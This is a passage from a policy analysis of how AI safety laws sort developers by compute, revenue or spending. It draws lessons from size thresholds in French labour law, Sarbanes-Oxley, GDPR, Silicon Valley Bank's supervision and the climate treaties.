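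If legislators lower the compute threshold, ability to pay becomes a bigger concern and a separate financial test becomes more useful. At the 2024 chip prices used earlier, a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million, and $2 million would be 14% of that.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, made the main case for defining the top class by the company in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Ball became a White House adviser on AI soon afterwards. The paper proposed covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure was only an illustration. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought that five to ten American firms were then working at the frontier.

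Ability to pay is secondary to their main point, which is that much of the danger comes from how a company operates. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. No rule about the properties of a model would address either failure. Two models can also be more dangerous together than separately. For example, a developer's best model might be a skilled autonomous agent with no special knowledge of pathogens, while a much weaker model has that knowledge. A law that regulates each model separately could fail to cover the risk of combining them.

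Ball and Ramakrishnan compared AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory doesn't usually make that drug more dangerous. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so American law supervises many banks as institutions. Company-based rules also don't have to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust and combine their models, so a law that requires a report on each new one has to specify how much change makes a model new. A company could instead report at regular intervals on any new abilities it has found in its systems.

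They also saw a problem with basing duties on dangerous capabilities. Developers would then have a reason not to look for such capabilities, and the public depends heavily on developers to look. Basing duties on spending doesn't create this problem, because a company can't avoid knowing what it spends.

An obvious objection is that a developer could split its research among several companies to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan replied that courts and regulators have long experience with this trick. Banking law, for instance, treats companies under common control as one. With so few firms near the frontier, an attempt would also be easy to notice. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft statute, includes a common-control rule under which owning 25% of a company's voting interests counts as control. A start-up that sold a quarter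 of its votes to Google would therefore apparently have Google's AI spending added to its own.

Ball and Ramakrishnan had more trouble with the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. They answered that the leading firms would still pose special risks and need special rules, which is true but doesn't help with the other companies. If only a few firms behind the frontier had the dangerous abilities, a second company-based scheme might cover them. Otherwise, they suggested strengthening critical infrastructure against attack and, with more doubt, restricting who may possess powerful models. They admitted that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate these risks. They wrote this in July 2025, and trailing companies have since come within months of the leaders in hacking ability.

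### The case for revenue

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wants legislators to base thresholds on revenue. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argued that a company with large sales can afford lawyers and auditors, while a company that has spent a lot on training may have no money left. They estimated that up to 90% of the cost of developing a model goes to experiments and failed attempts before the final training run. A start-up with a modest final run could therefore exceed a $100 million cost threshold.

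They also thought that nobody could calculate a model's cost reliably. DeepSeek made one of its smaller models by training Meta's open Llama model on worked answers from a DeepSeek model. By their estimate, the final training run cost under $1,000. Producing the answers probably cost millions, and all the research behind both companies' models might come to nearly $1 billion. A start-up that builds on an open model often can't find these figures, but it knows its own revenue, which an accountant can check.

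Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in the companies that a revenue threshold would exempt. In a later a16z interview, *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Guido Appenzeller said he had sat in on these companies' board meetings and seen them struggle with regulation. He has first-hand knowledge as well as a financial interest, and outsiders can't easily separate the two. The point about attributing costs is easy to check and seems right, but the claims about how badly rules hurt start-ups rely mostly on the firm's own account.

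The thresholds that Appenzeller and Perault favoured were also very high. They considered the $5 million revenue threshold in a Colorado proposal far too low, and thought that the $100 billion threshold in a Texas proposal would probably separate start-ups from large companies. At $100 billion, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have had any of the heavier duties in 2025, although both were making some of the most capable models. Such a threshold would protect young companies from larger competitors but would do almost nothing to prevent catastrophes.

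Revenue is generally a poor measure of danger. A developer that doubles its prices and keeps its customers doubles its revenue without changing its models, and one that gives away the weights of a powerful model may earn nothing. Revenue does roughly indicate how widely paying customers use a company's models, though a free model can be used just as widely. Wide use matters for one kind of risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out that an attack on a system with hundreds of millions of users could make businesses and government agencies fail at the same time, even if the model itself had no catastrophic abilities.

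### Testing the tests

A revenue test can exempt a well-funded lab that has no product to sell. Investors valued the American lab Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in 2025, for example, before it had released a product. A revenue test can also put the heavier duties on a conglomerate with a mediocre model. SB 53 counts the gross revenue of a developer and all its affiliates, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows, so income from unrelated businesses counts as much as income from AI.

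Anthropic has proposed a way around both problems. *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, from July 2025, gave possible thresholds of about $100 million in yearly revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. By June 2026, Anthropic (2026) was proposing to cover developers of models above 10^25 FLOP that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test can cover a laboratory without sales, and the revenue test excludes income from unrelated products such as soap.

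Anthropic also has an interest here, since it is a large developer and would have the duties itself. It praised SB 53 for sparing smaller companies, which counts somewhat against the common suspicion that large companies support regulation to burden smaller rivals. However, Anthropic loses little from the exemption while its main competitors are large.

The table shows which of five hypothetical companies would have the heavier duties under each proposed financial test. Each company has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and its finances have been steady for three years.

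| Company (yearly revenue; yearly spending on frontier AI) | SB 53 | Ball and Ramakrishnan | Ball's draft | Anthropic | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab with no sales ($0; $3 billion) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lab with few sales ($30 million; $900 million) | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conglomerate with no AI sales ($80 billion; $150 million) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Successful AI company ($600 million, all from AI; $250 million) | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
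| Lean start-up ($10 million; $100 million) | No | No | No | No | No |

Ball's draft has a spending threshold of $1 billion over three years, one-third of the yearly rate in Ball's paper with Ramakrishnan. The draft has no revenue test, while the FRONTIER Act has the same spending threshold but also requires $50 million in revenue.

The FRONTIER Act's joint test fixes two of the mistakes that a pure revenue test makes. It covers the lab with few sales and exempts the conglomerate. The conglomerate could easily lose that exemption, however, because the U.S. House of Representatives bill counts spending on any kind of AI development, while Ball's draft counts only frontier research. If the conglomerate also spent $250 million a year on warehouse robots, its three-year total would be $1.2 billion, and its one mediocre frontier model would subject it to the heavier duties.

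The bill fails most clearly with the lab that has no sales, which could spend $3 billion a year indefinitely and remain in the lowest class. Rep. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that the bill focused on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". This lab could well be one of them. It would still have to report incidents and obey emergency orders. But a transparency report is required only when a developer makes a model available to others, so a lab that kept its models to itself would never have to produce one. It also wouldn't have to send regular summaries of risks from internal use, which would be the most useful reports from such a lab but are required only of large developers.

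The revenue requirement seems to achieve little at this level. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI in three years can afford a safety framework and an audit whether or not it has customers. At $2 million a year, they would cost 0.6% of its average annual spending on AI. Removing the requirement would bring in the lab without sales and change nothing for the other four companies.

The successful AI company shows the opposite weakness in tests based on spending. It could pay $2 million out of less than two days' revenue, yet it would avoid the heavier duties under both spending-only tests and under the FRONTIER Act. In the interview, a16z worried instead that such companies would be treated too strictly. One start-up with few employees had reached annualized sales of $500 million after about 15 months, and a16z thought it unfair that California would then treat it like Google. The start-up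 can afford the duties, and if it has no compliance staff yet, the law could give it some time to hire them.

California gives a fast-growing company some time, because its test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A start-up that began selling in January 2027 and earned $900 million that year would not count as large until January 2028. The FRONTIER Act's test would apply on the first day of every month and cover the previous 36 months, and the Act's 90-day delay would begin once a company met the test. Monthly checks suit a fast-growing industry better, if small companies can keep their accounts up to date.

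None of the tests puts the heavier duties on the lean start-up, no matter how dangerous its model is. Financial tests work best when dangerous abilities are expensive to develop. Once those abilities become cheap, a developer can build a dangerous model without spending $1 billion.

### Too poor to be safe

Many people would say that a company that can't afford to make a dangerous product safe shouldn't make it. An airline with two planes has to inspect its engines even if the inspections take all its profit, and it has to stop flying if it can't pay for them.

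The economists' rule from the previous section mostly supports this view. Suppose a start-up's model would bring benefits of $800,000 to the company and its customers combined, and the $1 million test would prevent all $5 million of the model's expected harm. Society would lose $4.2 million if the start-up released the model without the test and $200,000 if it paid for the test first, so it would be best not to release the model at all.

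Now suppose the model would bring benefits of $3 million, but the company would receive only $800,000 and its customers the rest. With the test, society would gain $2 million, but the company would lose $200,000, so it would drop the project. Requiring the test would therefore block a worthwhile product, while exempting the company would leave society with a $2 million loss. A subsidy for part of the test's cost would let the company run the test and still release the model.

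What a venture-backed start-up can afford depends largely on what its investors will fund. Appenzeller of a16z said that a couple of doctoral students can sometimes raise more than $100 million. Investors who will put up $100 million for a model will probably add $2 million if the law requires it. If they won't, they may not think the model is worth much more than it costs.

Appenzeller argues more convincingly that small companies lack the time and staff to comply. Some have seven employees, most with doctorates in computer science and none with legal training. The Future Society assumed in its estimate that internal testing would take five people working full time for three months. A company of seven couldn't spare them, and it would fall behind its competitors while it looked for outside help. The dollar figures leave out this burden. It is a good reason to simplify the paperwork and help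 small companies find testers, but a weak one for letting a potentially dangerous model go untested.

Appenzeller and Perault also warned that heavy duties would leave a few large companies in control of the market and give customers less choice. In the interview, Appenzeller added that nearly all of America's most valuable companies, except Microsoft, were start-ups or did not exist 20 years ago. He exaggerated, since Amazon already had over $8 billion in sales in 2005, but new companies have overtaken old ones. Concentration may also affect safety. If most businesses rely on the same model, one flaw can disrupt them all. But having more developers near the frontier also creates more places where an accident could start.

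Safety duties probably add little to concentration among companies that train frontier models from scratch, because the cost of chips already keeps most others out. They could affect developers that build on open models far more. The Future Society's lowest figure for compliance costs, €0.82 million, is more than 800 times what Appenzeller and Perault thought DeepSeek's final training run on Llama had cost. If everyone who adapted an open model had to pay that much, almost all would stop, including the great majority whose models are harmless.

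## What have size limits done in other fields of regulation?

Size limits in other fields have led some firms to stay small on purpose. In American banking, a higher limit kept one fast-growing bank under lighter supervision for at least three extra years, and the bank later failed. But treating all firms alike also has drawbacks. When the EU's privacy law took effect, websites dropped many of their technology suppliers and tended to keep the biggest ones. How much of this applies to AI depends mainly on what the limit measures and how fast the firms grow.

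### Firms that stay small

Many French labour laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used this threshold to estimate what the laws cost. It started from a standard model in which people differ in managerial talent and better managers run larger firms. The number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases if there is no threshold. But a manager who would otherwise employ 52 people may stop at 49 to avoid the laws, and the more the laws cost, the more managers will do this. The paper fitted the model to data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that the cost of the laws was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

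That sounds small, but it matters a lot to a firm with 49 employees. Suppose each one costs €40,000 a year. Hiring a fiftieth adds €40,000 in pay, and the laws then add about

0.023 × 50 × €40,000 = €46,000,

so the fiftieth employee costs more than twice as much as the forty-ninth.

The loss to the whole economy is much less certain. An earlier version of the study by Garicano and colleagues, using data from 2002 to 2007, estimated it at below 1% of GDP if wages can adjust freely and above 5% if they can't fall. In both cases workers lost the most and small firms gained.

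American audit rules have a similar threshold. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made listed companies check the controls on their own accounts and have an auditor confirm the result. The auditor requirement has applied only to companies with a "public float" (the market value of shares held by outside investors) of at least $75 million (Dharmapala, 2016, *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Sarbox Section 404(B)*). *The effect of SOX section 404* (Iliev, 2010) used companies below the threshold, which could delay complying, as a comparison group. It found that the rule led companies to report their earnings more cautiously, as intended, but on balance reduced the market value of small firms.

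Between 2003 and 2006 the Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly postponed the rule for companies under $75 million, and some of them acted to stay below that limit. They invested less than similar firms, paid out more cash to shareholders, announced more bad news, and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. Investing less makes a company smaller, but moving shares from outsiders to insiders only lowers its measured size, because the limit counted only outsiders' shares.

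### AI developers near a threshold

AI developers have little reason to hold down their revenue to avoid safety duties. Suppose again that the heavier duties cost $2 million a year, and that a company makes 10 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. Giving up $20 million in sales would lose it as much as the duties cost, so it would gain by staying under $500 million only if its sales would otherwise be between $500 million and $520 million. A company growing by 4% a year would spend a year in that range, but one that doubles its sales every year would pass through it in about three weeks. If the duties cost $20 million, the range would be wider, but the faster-growing company would still pass through it in about six months. Splitting the company would not help much either, since California counts affiliates' revenue.

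A developer can get just below the compute threshold of 10^26 operations by trimming its training text slightly, as shown earlier. This is more like moving shares to insiders than like refusing to hire. The benefit is largest for a company that has never passed the threshold, because it would avoid all of SB 53's duties. A company that is already a frontier developer would avoid only the transparency report on its next model.

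Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations is weak evidence of such avoidance. Efficient training saves money with or without a law, and Anthropic volunteered the information and wants a lower threshold.

Outsiders could hardly detect avoidance with the French method. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 implies about 53 models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. If these were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the number within 10% of the upper threshold would be

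53 × log10(1/0.9) ≈ 2.4.

If four more developers trimmed their training runs to get under the compute threshold, about six models would be just below it instead of two. Outsiders probably couldn't detect that change, because they have only rough estimates of most models' training compute, while Garicano and colleagues had data on every firm in France.

Companies can also stay outside SB 53 by not training a model themselves. *More on SB 53*, a critical blog post written before the bill passed, pointed out that a company with over $500 million in revenue could do this by customising a model licensed from another developer. A reader objected that the bill counts the original training run when a developer modifies a model, but the law's definition of a frontier developer, described earlier, supports the post's reading. The post predicted that large companies outside the AI industry would license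 models regardless of the law, since training one is so expensive. Licensing therefore isn't good evidence that a company is avoiding the law, and it does little harm if the original developer has the full duties.

Outsourcing the training would be more worrying. According to the post, size limits can favour large buyers who hand a regulated activity to small, exempt suppliers. A bank could pay an independent start-up to train a frontier model for it. The start-up would have only the basic duties unless its own revenue passed $500 million, and the bank's revenue would not count towards that limit because a supplier is not an affiliate. This is a prediction from the wording of the law, not a known case.

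### Do the smallest firms pay the most?

Across the American economy, the relationship between firm size and compliance spending is more complicated than the usual argument for exemptions, which is that compliance takes a larger share of a small firm's money. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) scored 19,636 job tasks by how closely they relate to regulation. It used the scores to estimate how much of each occupation's work is compliance, then applied the results to survey data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. On its most cautious measure, the average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance.

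Compliance spending as a share of wages was highest at firms with around 500 employees. It was 47% higher there than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest.

The smallest firms pay less partly because of exemptions, so this doesn't refute the argument for them. Trebbi and colleagues tested this by looking at how firms' costs changed when federal agencies changed their requirements, which affected some industries and places more than others. They found that lighter requirements help explain small firms' lower costs, but found no evidence that laxer enforcement does. Costs fall again above 500 employees because large firms can give the work to specialists, while mid-sized firms face most of the rules without those economies of scale.

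An AI company that has just passed $500 million in revenue and has few compliance staff is in this position, even if it employs far fewer than 500 people.

The study also leaves out some costs that could be large for AI developers. It does not separately measure the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, which every developer has when a new kind of law takes effect. It excludes payments to outside lawyers, accountants and other advisers. A survey put these payments at only 8.7% of compliance costs in manufacturing and 2.8% in finance, but they could matter more where AI developers have to pay for independent audits.

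### Rules that apply to nearly everyone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, made handling personal data costlier and legally riskier for firms of almost every size. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for jobs such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the top suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%, mostly among suppliers that use personal data.

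Economists usually measure concentration by adding up the squares of all firms' market shares. In a market of five equal firms, this total would rise 17% if one firm grew from 20% of the market to about 36% and the other four shrank equally. That would be a big change for one week, although some websites may have dropped suppliers out of caution and brought them back later. A supplier that lost customers did not necessarily go out of business.

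*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2020), an earlier presentation of the work, gave two reasons why a privacy law might favour large suppliers. They have more resources for compliance, and websites may prefer them because their products are better. An exemption for small suppliers would help only with compliance costs. It could also strengthen websites' preference for large suppliers if they came to see exempt ones as risky.

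The same could happen to an AI start-up. A hospital choosing between two models may prefer the one whose developer has a published safety framework and a yearly audit, so a start-up without them could lose the sale even though the law doesn't require it to have either. The effect is likely to be weaker than under the GDPR, which can hold websites responsible for what their suppliers do with personal data. SB 53 gives a developer's customers no comparable duties.

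### Silicon Valley Bank

After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress set stricter standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the general threshold to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, apply stricter standards to banks with at least $100 billion. The Federal Reserve did so, but applied a lighter version to most banks between $100 billion and $250 billion.

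Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) lent to technology companies and held their deposits. It had just over $50 billion in assets at the start of 2018, according to Davis Polk, an American law firm. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. In March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on sales of securities. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day. The bank expected them to withdraw more than $100 billion the day after, but regulators closed it before they could.

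The Federal Reserve's own 2023 review found that the higher threshold delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. Scheduled hours of supervision fell by over 40% between 2017 and 2020, even as the bank grew. When SVB passed $100 billion in 2021, its team of supervisors expanded from about eight people to 20, but the new team inherited the bank's good ratings and found it hard to lower them. Because of long transition periods, some of the stricter rules still did not apply when SVB failed, 21 months after passing the threshold.

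The Federal Reserve also worked out what the older rules would have required of a bank with SVB's finances:

| Requirement | SVB's rules in March 2023 | Rules without the relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Stress test by the Fed | First one due in 2024 | Every year from 2020 |
| Stress test by the bank, covering its capital | None | Twice a year |
| Internal test of its ability to pay out cash | Every quarter | Every month |
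| Enough liquid assets for 30 days of heavy withdrawals | Reduced requirement, due in late 2023, which SVB would have met | Full requirement, which SVB would have missed by about $14 billion in February 2023 |
| Unrealised losses on bonds available for sale | SVB could leave them out of its capital | Would have cut its capital by $1.9 billion at the end of 2022 |

It isn't clear that the older rules would have saved SVB. Another $14 billion in liquid assets would have covered only about a tenth of the money that customers withdrew or were about to withdraw. The Fed's 2022 stress test might have missed the danger, because its severe scenario assumed that interest rates would fall, as the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* noted. To save the bank, the rules would have had to make it hold safer assets or raise capital before its customers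 panicked. The strictest rules applied to banks with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, and the Fed acknowledged that SVB might have managed its size and foreign business to stay below those thresholds.

#### The dispute over the relaxation

The Fed's review put SVB's managers first among the causes of the failure. It also blamed the Fed's supervisors and the relaxation, but warned that it is hard to tell how much each cause contributes to a single event. Later that year, the Fed's Inspector General gave the relaxation a smaller role. According to Davis Polk, the Inspector General found that the relaxation had weakened supervision only while SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets, and was more critical of the supervisory staff.

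In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, announced the first findings of a review by the consulting firm Starling (Once, 2026, *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*). Bowman said that supervisors knew or should have known of the bank's weaknesses by March 2022, and that the relaxation had not caused their delays. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the report an attempt to rewrite history to justify more deregulation. The Fed did not release the full text, and the preliminary findings mostly reassess three earlier government reviews, according to Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*.

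These accounts conflict less than they seem to. By March 2022 the Fed was supervising SVB as a large bank, so its slowness that year is little evidence of how lighter supervision affected the bank before 2021. Most plausibly, the relaxation let SVB's problems build up, and supervisors then failed to act on them quickly enough.

#### What this means for AI

A delay like the one in moving SVB to the stricter class could be worse in AI. SVB took about five years to quadruple in size, and the rules still lagged behind it. A developer that doubles in size every year would quadruple in two years. If its safety duties began 21 months after it passed a threshold, it would be more than three times as large by then, and its models could be several generations more advanced.

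A developer below the AI thresholds would also have less oversight than SVB, which always had examiners, because no one has a legal duty to inspect an exempt developer. But SVB's examiners had 31 open findings against it when it failed, which shows that putting a company in the top class doesn't guarantee that anyone will make it fix its problems.

The government could limit the damage from SVB's failure by protecting all its depositors, at an estimated cost of $16.1 billion to the deposit insurance fund. It can't limit the damage from a dangerous model in a similar way once the model's weights are public. Size is also a better measure of danger in banking than in AI. A bank with $1 billion in deposits can't lose $40 billion of them in a day, so exempting it from the strictest rules is fairly safe. A small AI developer's revenue doesn't limit the harm its model could do.

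## Did unequal duties cost the climate treaties their members?

Unequal duties probably helped keep the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, and Canada gave them as one of its reasons for leaving. But the treaty that protects the ozone layer also has lighter duties for poorer countries, and every state has joined it. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, although that treaty let it choose its own target. The cost of the duties and the politics inside each country seem to explain more of this history than the inequality does.

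### The lists of 1992

Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992. Under Article 3, countries should protect the climate "in accordance with their common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should take the lead (United Nations, 1992). The quoted phrase combines the contributor-pays and ability-to-pay principles. In the preamble, the negotiators acknowledged that developed countries had produced most past and current emissions, and that developing countries' share would grow.

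The convention sorted countries into classes by name. Annex I listed the members of the OECD, mostly rich economies, together with Russia and other former communist states. These countries agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Those also listed in Annex II, which left out the former communist states, had to pay the agreed extra costs of developing countries' climate measures. All other countries had only general duties, such as counting their emissions, drawing up climate programmes and reporting on them. Under Article 4, how far they carried out these duties would depend on whether the rich countries provided the promised money and technology.

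Unequal duties did not drive any countries away from the convention at first. The United States was the first industrialised country to ratify it, and every nation eventually joined, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. But the duties were very light. Returning emissions to the 1990 level was only an aim, with no penalty for missing it, so governments had little reason to refuse the duties even though they were unequal.

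The lists were hard to change. A country could move onto Annex I only with its own approval, and few had reason to agree. Mexico joined the OECD in 1994 and South Korea in 1996, but both kept their lighter duties under the convention. So did Singapore and Qatar, which now have some of the highest incomes per person in the world.

### The Senate's two conditions

In Berlin in 1995, governments agreed to negotiate binding emission limits for the Annex I countries, with no new commitments for other countries. The US Senate responded in July 1997, five months before the final talks in Kyoto, by passing a resolution from Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The vote was 95 to 0, with five senators not voting (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997).

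In *S. Res. 98* (1997), the U.S. Senate resolved that the United States should not sign a treaty with new limits for Annex I countries unless it also included "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. The Senate also opposed signing any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy.

Senators wanted developing countries to "limit or reduce" their emissions, but did not demand equal duties. A slower rise is a kind of limit, so a treaty that cut American emissions by 7% and let India's grow by up to 40% might have met the Senate's condition on developing countries.

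The senators' reasons were mixed as well. They called the exemption "environmentally flawed", since developing countries' emissions were rising fast and might pass those of the OECD as early as 2015. They also feared that the "disparity of treatment", together with the size of the cuts, would reduce American jobs and trade. A senator could have that fear even if he thought the exemption was fair, because an American steelmaker that has to pay for its emissions may lose orders to a Chinese one that doesn't.

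The unanimous vote probably also overstates how strongly senators felt. In an article that a senator had printed in the Congressional Record (1997), the Republican politician Jack Kemp described the resolution as non-binding. Both senators who wanted a better treaty and those who wanted no treaty could vote for it.

### Kyoto's refusals and departures

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 did not meet the condition on developing countries, because it set no targets for them. It gave 38 industrialised countries binding emissions targets for 2008 to 2012, which together came to about 5% below 1990 levels. The American target was a 7% cut, and Canada's was 6%. President Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, where it would have lost.

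In March 2001 President George W. Bush wrote to four senators that he opposed Kyoto because it "exempts 80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. His objections matched the Senate's two conditions. The refusal nearly prevented the protocol from taking effect, because it had to cover 55% of the industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions and the United States accounted for 36%. Kyoto took effect only in 2005, after Russia had joined.

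Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 and announced its withdrawal in December 2011. Peter Kent, its environment minister, said that Kyoto could not work because it covered neither the United States nor China, the two largest emitters. He also said that staying in would cost Canada about $14 billion, mainly to buy emission credits from other countries. By 2009 Canada's emissions were roughly 17% above their 1990 level, while its target was 6% below that level. Because Canada left before the end of 2012, it never had to account for the gap.

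Kent complained about both China, which the treaty exempted from having a target, and the United States, which had refused its target. If Canada's government meant what it said, it was a conditional cooperator, and it might have objected to the American refusal even if China had accepted a target. But Canada was about to miss its own target by a wide margin, and a government in that position would probably rather discuss China's exemption than its own emissions.

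The other 36 countries with targets all met their commitments for 2008 to 2012, according to a 2016 study in *Climate Policy* by Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen. Nine had to buy credits to do so, and the former communist countries met theirs easily because their industries had collapsed in the 1990s. So Kyoto lost only 2 of its 38 members with binding targets, but those two had produced almost two-fifths of the group's carbon dioxide in 1990.

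#### What happened to the exempt countries

China passed the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide in about 2006. Between 1997 and 2012, China's yearly emissions rose by roughly 6 billion tonnes. Kyoto's targets, including the American one, would together have brought industrialised countries' emissions to only about 0.9 billion tonnes a year below their 1990 level. Developing countries' carbon dioxide emissions passed the OECD's well before 2015, earlier than the senators had forecast.

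Exempting developing countries was defensible in 1992. Negotiators expected those countries' emissions to grow, and even in 2012 the average Chinese person emitted less than half as much as the average American. But Kyoto had no rule for moving a country into the group with emissions targets as it became richer or its emissions rose, so a temporary concession became permanent.

When governments agreed a second round of Kyoto targets for 2013 to 2020, Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined to take part. Japan objected that the protocol covered too small a share of the world's emissions. The countries that accepted targets produced about 15% of the total. The second round took legal effect on 31 December 2020, the day it ended.

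### Paris: each country sets its own duty

The Paris Agreement of 2015 doesn't use the lists. Every member has to submit a climate pledge, update it every five years and report on its progress, but it decides for itself what to promise and isn't legally bound to meet its target. Developed countries still have to help pay for developing countries' measures, and each new pledge is supposed to go further than the last.

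This brought in almost every country. Only the United States, Iran, Libya and Yemen are outside the Paris Agreement, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Formally Exits Paris Climate Agreement for Second Time*. China, which had no target under Kyoto, promised in 2025 to cut its emissions to 7% to 10% below their peak by 2035.

The drawback was that countries pledged too little. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) calculated in October 2026 that the pledges, if every country kept them, would cut the world's emissions by 11% to 15% between 2025 and 2035. Keeping the overshoot of 1.5°C of warming as small as possible would require a cut of 45%, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reported. The UN's climate secretariat, which counted only the 154 countries that had submitted recent pledges, found a cut of 6% between 2019 and 2035, compared with the 60% needed for a reasonable chance of staying at 1.5°C,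 according to Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026).

Paris may still have achieved something. Emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year since 2016. If the earlier rate had continued for ten years, emissions in 2025 would have been about

58.4 × (1.017 / 1.008)^10 ≈ 64 billion tonnes

instead of 58.4 billion. UNEP gave the agreement a "pivotal" role in lowering the warming it expects, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* noted in an article on the 2025 edition of the report. It's hard to know how much of the slowdown to credit to the treaty, because solar panels and batteries became far cheaper over the same years. And the improvement may have stopped. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) found that governments' combined efforts had essentially stalled for five years, and that their targets for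 2035 had not meaningfully improved the outlook.

Poorer countries also complain of unfairness, saying that rich countries haven't paid what they promised. COP31, the climate conference held in Turkey in November 2026, ended in a dispute over money. *COP31 Ends Chaotically as Rich Nations Torpedo Climate Finance*, an account by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, put most of the blame on rich countries. None of the poorer countries has left the Paris Agreement over this. They would gain little by leaving, since they set their own targets and many have made part of their pledge conditional on outside support.

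### The United States, in and out

President Obama brought the United States into the Paris Agreement in 2016. President Trump took it out in 2020, President Biden brought it back in February 2021, and Trump took it out again. The second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), an official notice to the treaty's members. *So long, Paris* (Schonhardt, 2026) reported that no other country has left.

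Paris let each country set its own target, yet Trump's stated reason for leaving sounds like the complaint about Kyoto. In 2017 he called the agreement "very unfair" to the United States and objected that China could let its emissions rise for years. More recently he has called it a "rip off". If he thought the American target was too heavy, he could have submitted a lighter one, with some embarrassment but no legal penalty. He might still have resented the comparison with China or the payments to poorer countries.

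The United States is now leaving the 1992 convention as well. It gave notice on 27 February 2026, and the withdrawal will take effect a year later, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). The decision came out of a general review in which Trump told the secretary of state to find treaties and organisations "contrary to the interests of the United States", as Scientific American reported. The resulting order covered 66 of them, according to WRI's *STATEMENT* (2026), so the government was probably not reacting to how the convention divides duties among its members.

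Encouraged by the Democrats' victories in November's congressional elections, American lawmakers, governors and former officials went to COP31 in large numbers and promised that the country would rejoin Paris "with humility", according to Volcovici (2026), in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*. The country won't rejoin soon. Rep. Yassamin Ansari, one of the Democrats there, thought the United States could resume a leading role only under a Democratic president from 2029, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reported. The United States will also have to rejoin the convention first, because only the convention's members can belong to Paris.

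UNEP expects 2.6°C of warming if countries keep their pledges, about 0.1°C more than it expected a year earlier. It attributed the increase to the American withdrawal and to revised figures for past emissions. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, according to AP's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026), but UNEP found that the other large economies all either cut their emissions that year or slowed the growth in them. If countries did only as much as their rivals, some should have reduced their efforts after the largest historical emitter announced in January 2025 that it was leaving. Some may still do so, because one year is too short to rule it out.

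#### The International Court of Justice

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave a unanimous advisory opinion on what states owe one another over climate change. The judges concluded that a country's freedom to set its own Paris target is limited, because each pledge must reflect the country's highest possible ambition and help to keep warming to 1.5°C. They also concluded that customary international law requires all states to take due care to prevent serious harm to the climate, whether or not they belong to the treaties. On this view the United States will still have a duty to act after February 2027, although no treaty will specify how much it must do.

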